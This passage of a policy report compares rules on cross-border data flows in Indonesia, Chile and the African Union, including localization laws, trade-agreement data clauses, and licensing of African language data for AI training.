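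The court rejected the petition on 19 January 2026. Penasthika (2026), in *Cross-Border Personal Data Transfers*, explains that the court regarded transfers as administrative and technical matters for the executive, so the constitution did not require parliament to take part. The court also stressed the role of the data protection authority, which the 2022 law provides for but the government had not created. The ruling does not settle whether American law is adequate, and it came a month before Indonesia signed the final agreement.

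Government Regulation 33/2026, dated 16 July, sets out the procedure. According to Assegaf Hamzah & Partners' *PDP Law Updates* (2026), the authority is to assess other countries and publish a list of adequate ones. For countries not on the list, it is to issue standard contract clauses, and it must approve the internal rules that multinational groups use to move data between their own companies. Consent is a fallback only for one-off transfers that involve few people. It requires a prior risk assessment, and the sender must inform the authority.

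The regulation is due to apply fully on 16 January 2027. Assegaf Hamzah & Partners consider it already in force, with a transition period until that date. *Indonesia sets detailed data protection rules, but enforcement gaps remain* (Kurniawan, 2026) says it enters into force on that date. Either way, companies could then face fines of up to 2 percent of annual revenue. In September 2026 the authority still did not exist, and a draft decree to create it had been waiting for the president's approval since early in the year.

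Indonesia's problem so far is the lack of a data protection authority to confirm that transfers are allowed, more than any ban on them. Suppose an Indonesian online shop wants to keep its customer records on a server in California in January 2027. If there is still no authority, the shop will have no list of adequate countries and no official contract clauses. It cannot rely on consent, because the transfer is continuous and covers every customer. It could write its own contract and hope that a future authority accepts it.

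The regulation also affects AI training. It names AI as an example of the new technologies that require a privacy risk assessment. It also requires anyone who collects personal data indirectly, including from public sources, to notify the people concerned within 30 business days, which would be almost impossible for a developer that crawls millions of web pages. The 2022 law applies to companies abroad if their processing has legal consequences in Indonesia, so on paper the duty could cover foreign developers too. Indonesia would struggle to enforce it against a developer with no office or assets there.

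### The defence and the criticism

Indonesia's government says that transfers to the United States will comply with the 2022 law and mainly involve business data. Asia Times reports that the economics ministry gave assurances that the agreement covers commercial data, such as transactions and market research, and excludes sensitive personal or strategic data. Article 3.2 of the main text gives this some support because it refers to "the conduct of business", but the annex refers to moving "personal data" without limiting the kind.

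The government's stronger argument is economic. Indonesia exported $31 billion of goods to the United States in 2025, according to Antara News' *Indonesia eyes stronger US trade ties through reciprocal trade deal* (2026), and ministers say the agreement will make access to that market more certain. The exchange would be reasonable if that access were secure, but the November tariff proposal suggests it is not.

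Critics think the promise of adequacy should have followed an assessment. ERIA, a research institute for Southeast and East Asia, calls it "legally premature" in *Rethinking Indonesia-US cross-border personal data transfer*, and argues that American companies needed clarity about the new law more than a way around it. Assegaf Hamzah & Partners also argues that a trade agreement cannot replace the authority's own assessment. The draft decree would have the authority report to the president through the communications ministry, so it may find it hard to reject a conclusion that the president has already promised the United States.

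Public Citizen objects that the United States does not adequately protect personal data, particularly that of foreigners. This is the most important objection, and the government's assurances about business data do not answer it. Some of the group's other claims overstate what the agreement prohibits. It says that the agreement prohibits taxes on digital service providers, but Article 3.1 prohibits only those that discriminate against American companies. It also says that the agreement bars regulators from reviewing source code as a condition of market access, but omits that they may still demand the code for a specific investigation.

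### The other American deals

Indonesia was the seventh country to sign such an agreement, after Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, El Salvador, Guatemala and Malaysia. These deals regularly include digital clauses, but the terms vary. Argentina also promised to recognise the United States as adequate for data transfers, in a joint statement of November 2025. Malaysia obtained a footnote, absent from Indonesia's agreement, affirming its right to regulate in the public interest. Public Citizen doubts that such wording helps much, because governments have rarely won WTO cases by invoking a similar exception.

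The deals are also unstable. Makarim & Taira S.'s *Between Strategic Opportunities and Economic Anxiety in the U.S. Indonesia Trade Deal* cites a March 2026 news report of confusion after a Malaysian minister declared Malaysia's agreement void. The November proposal had the same maximum tariff, 18 percent, for Indonesia, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Malaysia and Thailand, although Thailand was not among the seven signatories. Signing had brought no visible advantage over Thailand in that proposal, though the final rates may differ.

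### Chile: open borders with exceptions

Chile made its commitments on data flows in very different circumstances, signing the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) with New Zealand and Singapore in June 2020. The three countries designed the agreement for small, trade-dependent economies and opened it to others. South Korea joined in 2024.

Under Article 4.3 of DEPA, each party must allow businesses to transfer information, including personal information, across borders electronically. Article 4.4 forbids a party to require companies to use or locate computers on its territory to do business there. A government may depart from either rule for a legitimate public policy objective, as long as the measure does not discriminate arbitrarily, serve as disguised protectionism or restrict more than the objective requires. A rule that kept genetic data in Chile to protect patients might pass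 this test, but one that kept all shopping records there to help local data centres probably would not.

DEPA also excludes most financial services, so a rule like India's on payment data would largely fall outside it. Except for a provision on open government data, it does not cover information that a government holds or that others process on its behalf. A public hospital's records would therefore normally remain under national control. The articles on data transfers and computer location are exempt from DEPA's dispute settlement, so another party could complain about a Chilean restriction but could not take it to arbitration under the agreement. Chile has accepted similar but enforceable rules in the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement that also includes New Zealand and Singapore.

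Chile kept its borders open to data while strengthening its privacy law. A law published in December 2024, and due to take effect on 1 December 2026, creates a data protection agency and allows transfers to countries with adequate data protection or under safeguards such as contracts. The government initially took the opposite approach to the Indian committee on AI training. Its AI bill, as introduced in May 2024, would have let developers analyse lawfully published works without permission or payment, unless the analysis was a disguised way of exploiting them.

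Chile also leads Latam-GPT, a language model meant to represent Latin America better than American or Chinese models do. Its National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) launched the first version in February 2026 after collecting material through universities, libraries and other institutions across the region. Strict data localization in each country would have left every partner with too little material to be of much use. The partners gain some influence over what goes into the model, but they still depend on foreign technology. CENIA had a budget of only about $550,000 and trained the first version on Amazon's cloud. Because the project is open, foreign companies can also benefit from the region's work without paying for it.

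### Openness chosen and openness conceded

Chile and Indonesia have both promised to let data leave. Chile's partners have made the same promise in return, but in the digital section of Indonesia's agreement with the United States, every obligation falls on Indonesia. DEPA, which Chile has signed, has a general exception for public policy, while the only qualification in Indonesia's data clauses is the phrase "appropriate protection". If the United States decides that Indonesia has broken a promise, Article 7.3 lets it act under its own law, which in practice could mean tariffs. Indonesia can leave the agreement on 30 days' notice, but it would risk the same response.

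Indonesia's 2022 law, passed well before the US tariff threats, already allowed data to leave the country on conditions much like Chile's, so Indonesia would not necessarily have kept its data at home without US pressure. Under that pressure, it gave up the right to judge for itself whether the United States met those conditions.

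## The African Union's 2022 framework and the practice of African states

African governments have tried to agree on data policy through the African Union (AU), which has 55 member states. The closest they have come to a common position is the *AU Data Policy Framework* (2022), which recommends letting data move as freely as possible between African countries and warns against broad data localization.

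### Guidance without legal force

The AU's Executive Council, made up mainly of foreign ministers, endorsed the framework in February 2022. The AU released it on 28 July, according to *The African Union’s Data Policy Framework* by King’ori, Quee and Dorwart.

The endorsement created no legal duties. The framework offers "principle-based guidance" that each government should adapt to its own conditions. *Five Takeaways From the 2022 African Union Data Policy Framework Brief*, by the African internet policy group CIPESA, confirms that the framework does not bind member states. Some passages are still worded like a treaty, such as the principle that members "shall cooperate in exchanging data".

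The AU does have a binding text on personal data, the Malabo Convention of 2014, which came into force in June 2023 after 15 states had ratified it. It bars companies from sending personal data outside the AU unless the destination protects the data adequately or the national authority approves the transfer. The convention applies only in states that have ratified it, and the framework urges the rest to do so.

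Germany's development agency helped pay for the framework, and the drafters' preference for independent data protection authorities resembles the European Union's approach. These facts are weak evidence of outside influence, because Ghana, Kenya, Senegal and South Africa had all passed similar laws before 2022.

### Sovereignty without a general duty to store data at home

The AU Data Policy Framework treats data sovereignty largely as a matter of capacity. Its principle on sovereignty calls for cooperation so that African countries can manage their own data, benefit from data flows and govern data properly. In this sense, a country whose regulator has no staff has little sovereignty over its data, even if all the servers are within its borders.

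The framework is much less favorable to localization. It says that some governments "erroneously" describe storing data domestically as sovereignty when it is really protectionism. It wants governments to weigh localization's costs and benefits, assess the possible harm to human rights, consult civil society and specify the kind of data concerned. Its examples of suitably specific rules are Nigeria's on financial data and Australia's on health data. The AU Commission, the union's executive arm, took part in a similar discussion before the framework was endorsed. The report of that session, the Internet Governance Forum's *Open Forum #18 Harmonising African regulation for cross-border data flows* (2021), urged African policymakers to think beyond "prohibitive notions" of localization.

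The framework's best argument against localization is that some African countries have far too few data centres to hold everything a strict law would keep at home, and that even a rule requiring only a local copy makes local companies pay for storage twice. Like the OECD and WTO, the framework also argues that security does not depend on where data is stored. It goes further and warns that storing all data locally exposes it to cyberattacks and foreign surveillance, which is plausible only where local facilities are weak.

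King’ori and colleagues reasonably read the framework as supporting sovereignty while discouraging broad localization, but a government could also use parts of it to defend localization. The framework affirms AU members' right to make data rules that suit their own interests, including rules that stop outsiders from "unfairly exploiting resources and local markets". A minister who wanted to reserve public archives for domestic AI companies could cite that line.

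The framework also defines sovereignty in two ways that can conflict. One passage defines it as a state's claim to control data generated in, or passing through, its national internet infrastructure. Another defines it as the principle that data falls under the law of the country where it is stored. If a Kenyan hospital stores its records in Ireland, Kenya has a claim to control them under the first definition, but Irish law governs them under the second. A government that accepted the second definition would have good reason to keep the records at home, a policy the framework discourages.

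### Sorting data before moving it

Rules that cover only certain data require a way to classify data. The framework first separates personal from non-personal data, because privacy law covers only personal data. It then recommends grading data by risk, with more protection for children's data and data with a security classification than for data already in the public domain. Sectors such as health and finance may need their own rules.

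The framework recommends that each country's data regulator issue guidelines on data categories as one of its first tasks, and that AU bodies develop a shared scheme. It does not supply a common list itself. It also warns that special rules for one sector can cut that sector's data off from data in other sectors.

Panellists at a United Nations internet forum in December 2024 wanted categories to determine which data should stay at home and which countries could share, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #14 Data Without Borders* (2024). Depending on who defines them, such categories could limit localization to a few sensitive datasets. But a government that classified most data as "sensitive" would in effect impose broad localization, much as China does with its category of "important data".

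### How data would move between African states

The drafters' scale for transfers of personal data resembles the OECD and WTO's but has only three steps. An open system relies mostly on voluntary industry standards, as in the United States. A conditional system sets out safeguards in law, as in the EU. A limited system combines government approval with local storage or processing, as in China or Russia.

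The drafters say the conditional system best balances protection and openness, but warn that it can burden companies with paperwork. They leave the choice of system to each government. Vellum's *What will cross border transfers on the African continent look like* reads the recommendations as pointing towards open transfers for non-personal data and conditional transfers for personal data.

The framework lists much the same requirements for all three systems, including compatible technology and staff with the skills to create value from data. A poor state that closes its borders to data flows would therefore still have to pay to build capacity.

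For data flows within Africa, the framework proposes a "Cross Border Data Flows Mechanism" modelled on instruments from the OECD and ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc. It would rest on common criteria for adequacy and on reciprocity, with each country accepting data on the terms it expects from others. A new body would coordinate national authorities and oversee transfers of personal data, and existing regional courts could hear disputes.

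Suppose a clinic in Togo wants specialists in Ghana to read its patients' scans. Both countries would place the scans in the same category. Togo's authority would use the shared criteria to judge Ghana's data protection, and the clinic could then send the scans without negotiating its own arrangement. If Ghana's specialists misused them, the two authorities would have an agreed way to handle any complaint together.

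This design favours countries that already have working privacy regulators. Digital Watch's *Challenges and opportunities in Africa's digital transformation* reports that a speaker at the December 2024 forum said two thirds of African countries had data protection laws. The remaining third would struggle to pass an adequacy test. Companies there could still use contracts to receive data, as the drafters note, but a contract offers little protection if nobody can enforce it. The framework calls for a mechanism that allows for different levels of readiness, but does not settle how far standards should be relaxed for a country that has no regulator.

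### The follow-up texts

The AU Commission has since drafted three documents to put the framework into practice. The first sets common standards for categorising and sharing data, and the second proposes "collaborative trust mechanisms" for moving data between member states. The third is a strategy for open government data, intended partly to supply data for AI development in Africa.

Panafrican News Agency's *AU begins talks on cross-border continental data sharing regulations* reports that experts from member states reviewed all three at a workshop in Addis Ababa from 1 to 4 December 2025. The workshop could not adopt them. Its results were to inform the final versions, which would then go to the AU's policy bodies.

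African communications ministers had an obvious opportunity to advance the three draft texts when they met in Libreville, Gabon, in late October 2026. The United Nations Economic Commission for Africa reports that they called for stronger digital sovereignty and faster work on digital infrastructure. Romero Rams (2026), in *África demanda acelerar implementación de compromisos digitales*, adds that the AU's infrastructure commissioner, Lerato Mataboge, urged countries to cooperate on data governance and invest in regional data centres. Neither account mentions the adoption of the texts, which suggests, but does not prove, that they remained drafts.

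Other African bodies have also been writing data rules. allAfrica's *Vers un cadre commun de gouvernance des données en Afrique centrale* (2026) describes a workshop in Brazzaville on 19 and 20 October to validate a common framework for the eleven states of the Central African economic community, including rules for secure cross-border flows. A few days later, AU members validated a continental framework for health data, which still had to go through the AU's approval process. allAfrica's *AU Member States Validate African Continental Health Data Governance Framework* (2026) presents it as a way to share data for disease surveillance while each state governs its own. If these frameworks use different categories, a company could face continental, regional and health rules for the same file.

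### The Digital Trade Protocol

The African Continental Free Trade Area, a trade agreement that nearly all AU members have signed, offers a route to binding rules. The framework recognises the agreement's value but warns that trade agreements alone are not the right instruments for governing data flows. In February 2024, AU leaders nevertheless adopted the agreement's Digital Trade Protocol, which covers data flows. The Executive Council had endorsed the AU's guidelines for negotiators on data provisions only that month. Leaders adopted the protocol's annexes a year later.

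The protocol bans customs duties on digital products sent electronically, but only if they originate in a state that is party to it. A Kenyan film would enter Ghana duty-free, while Ghana could still charge a duty on an American one. South Africa, which long resisted a permanent ban on such duties at the WTO, can support this rule without contradiction, because the rule lowers barriers between African states and still lets them tax products from elsewhere.

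An origin rule is difficult to apply to software. Programmers in Lagos might write an app that runs on an American company's servers and answers questions with a Chinese AI model. Customs officials would need to decide how much of the app's value came from Africa. A high threshold for that share would exclude most African AI products, because they depend on foreign computing, while a low one would let foreign companies qualify through a small local office.

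The protocol requires parties to allow cross-border data transfers, including transfers of personal data, when a business from another party needs them for digital trade. It also stops them from making local servers a condition of doing business. Both rules have a public policy exception much like the one in Chile's DEPA, and another for essential security interests. A separate annex covers cross-border transfers in more detail.

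The protocol goes much further on data than the E-Commerce Agreement. Many of the African states that stayed out of that agreement negotiated these stronger commitments with one another, so they cannot all have stayed out because they oppose data flows.

AU leaders have adopted the protocol, but it takes effect only once 22 states have ratified it, and it binds only the states that ratify. National law is still the better guide to what a company can do.

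### What national laws require

According to a count cited in the African Union's 2023 guidelines, localization measures worldwide rose from 67 in 2017 to 144 in 2021. The count does not show how many African governments adopted such measures, but four national cases give some idea of how their approaches vary.

| Country | What must stay at home | What may leave |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 2024 policy | Government data that bears on national security and sovereignty | Personal data, under the conditions in privacy law |
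| Kenya, 2021 regulations | At least one copy of data processed for strategic state purposes, such as elections and public health care | The same data, if a copy stays, and other personal data with safeguards |
| Nigeria, rules from 2011 onwards | Government data, and the routing of domestic card payments | Other personal data, with adequate protection or on another legal ground |
| Rwanda, 2021 law | Personal data, by default | Personal data, if the company holds a certificate allowing storage abroad |

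South Africa moved furthest towards the AU's position. Its draft policy of April 2021 declared that data generated in South Africa was the country's property, wherever the technology company was based. It would have kept data classed as critical information infrastructure inside the country and required a local copy of citizens' data for law enforcement. The final policy, published in May 2024, dropped the ownership claim and required only a narrow class of government data to be stored in the country. A 2021 survey of African views would have put South Africa among the continent's strictest states, which shows how unreliable a draft is as evidence of a country's position.

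For personal data, a South African company mainly has to follow the Protection of Personal Information Act. It may send the data abroad if the recipient is subject to a law, binding company rules or a contract that protects the data adequately, or on other grounds such as the person's consent. The 2024 policy is not a statute, so the government can revise it more easily than the act.

Nigeria comes close to the sector-by-sector approach the framework recommends. Since 2011, its central bank has required domestic card transactions to pass through switches inside the country, and its technology agency later issued guidelines telling companies to host government data locally. The Data Protection Act of 2023 lets other personal data leave the country if the recipient offers adequate protection.

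Rwanda, by contrast, requires companies to store personal data in the country unless the supervisory authority has given them a certificate to store it elsewhere. The authority can grant certificates freely, so the law may cause little trouble in practice, but companies still need its approval and cannot store data abroad simply by meeting a published standard.

An earlier Rwandan case shows how such control can work against African integration. In 2017 Rwanda's utilities regulator fined the local branch of MTN, a South African telecommunications group, about $8.5 million for running its information systems from a hub in Uganda, a neighbouring country in the same regional economic community. The AU hopes a single digital market will bring the kind of savings that regional hubs offer.

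All four governments belong to the African Union, which endorsed the framework. None of these rules breaches it, because the framework allows localization that is specific and justified. Kenya's and South Africa's rules probably pass that test, but Rwanda's general requirement to store personal data in the country is harder to reconcile with it. Tech & Biz News NG (2026) reports that experts at the 2026 conference of African data protection authorities in Abidjan still considered the continent's privacy laws fragmented and believed its trade ambitions depended on unifying them.

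### What the AU wants for AI training data

African AI developers more often have trouble getting enough data than keeping it. The framework describes "data deserts" in countries where many people lack the services that generate data. AI systems trained elsewhere may work poorly for these people, and a law that keeps data in the country cannot supply data that was never recorded.

The drafters therefore want restrictions on data processing to be clear and limited, so that they do not hinder low-risk processing for AI training. They also recommend narrow intellectual property rights. Copyright in a database should protect only a human author's original selection or arrangement of the data, not the data itself. This would help African start-ups train on foreign companies' databases, but it would help foreign developers train on African databases just as much.

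In the framework, the AU says it is asking other countries to treat digitally encoded genetic data as a biological resource under the Convention on Biological Diversity. Researchers could then use the data, and the people who look after the plants and animals it comes from would share in the benefits. The AU does not propose the same arrangement for language.

The AU adopted a Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy in July 2024, with a five-year plan, according to the OECD's database entry on the *AU Data Policy Framework*. In the strategy, the AU treats the lack of good African datasets, including data in African languages, as an obstacle to useful AI and asks governments to make more available. In April 2025, delegates at a summit in Kigali signed a declaration that includes plans for a framework for African open datasets and open AI models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Delegates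 at the Global AI Summit on Africa signed Africa Declaration*. Rwanda thus hosted an open-data initiative while its own law kept personal data in the country by default. The initiative and the law are compatible if the open datasets contain no personal data, but voice recordings often contain it.

### Open release or reserved benefits

People who collect African language data disagree about how open it should be. Mozilla, the American non-profit behind the Firefox browser, has published recordings from its Common Voice project under terms that let anyone use them for any purpose. Volunteers have recorded more than 2,000 hours in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language. A student in Kigali and a large American company can both use the recordings for free to build a speech recogniser.

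Two licences from 2025 are meant to change that bargain. Legal scholars at the University of Pretoria worked with colleagues in Kenya to develop one of them, the Nwulite Obodo licence, whose Igbo name refers to building up the community. It gives users in Africa and other developing countries access on generous terms, while users in richer countries must offer something in return, such as payment.

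Researchers linked to Lelapa AI, a South African company, developed the Esethu framework. Its licence also favours African users and is meant to use fees from others to fund further data collection. The researchers tested it on recordings of native speakers reading aloud in isiXhosa, one of South Africa's official languages. Both schemes let the community refuse a deal, whereas the Indian committee's proposed licence would force owners to accept payment.

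The case for such licences is strongest where the data is hard to replace, as with hours of transcribed speech in a language with few speakers. Without a licence, the speakers give up their bargaining power when they publish the data.

Critics can fairly object that these licences are not open in the usual sense, because open licences do not discriminate between users. If a researcher combines an Esethu dataset with others under ordinary open licences, the terms may conflict, leaving nobody able to publish the result legally. Location is also a crude measure of who deserves favourable terms. A Nairobi start-up with American investors might qualify for free use, while a Xhosa speaker working at a small charity in London might have to pay.

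Enforcement is a bigger problem. Even if a community could afford to sue abroad, it would have to discover that a developer had trained on its recordings and prove it. The AU's proposal for narrow database rights could make such a case harder, although recordings may have separate legal protection and a contract binds whoever signed it. Someone must also represent the community, but Hausa speakers live in several countries, and a university that holds the recordings has no obvious mandate to negotiate for them. Like the South Centre, the AU's framework suggests data trusts, but a trust for a language would still need rules on who its beneficiaries are.

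Developers might also decide that a language with few speakers is not worth the fee and leave it out. Its speakers would then keep control of their recordings but wait longer for a phone that works in their language. For a widely spoken language such as Swahili, which already has plenty of text and speech online, developers can more easily use other sources, so a restrictive licence on one dataset gives its owners little leverage.
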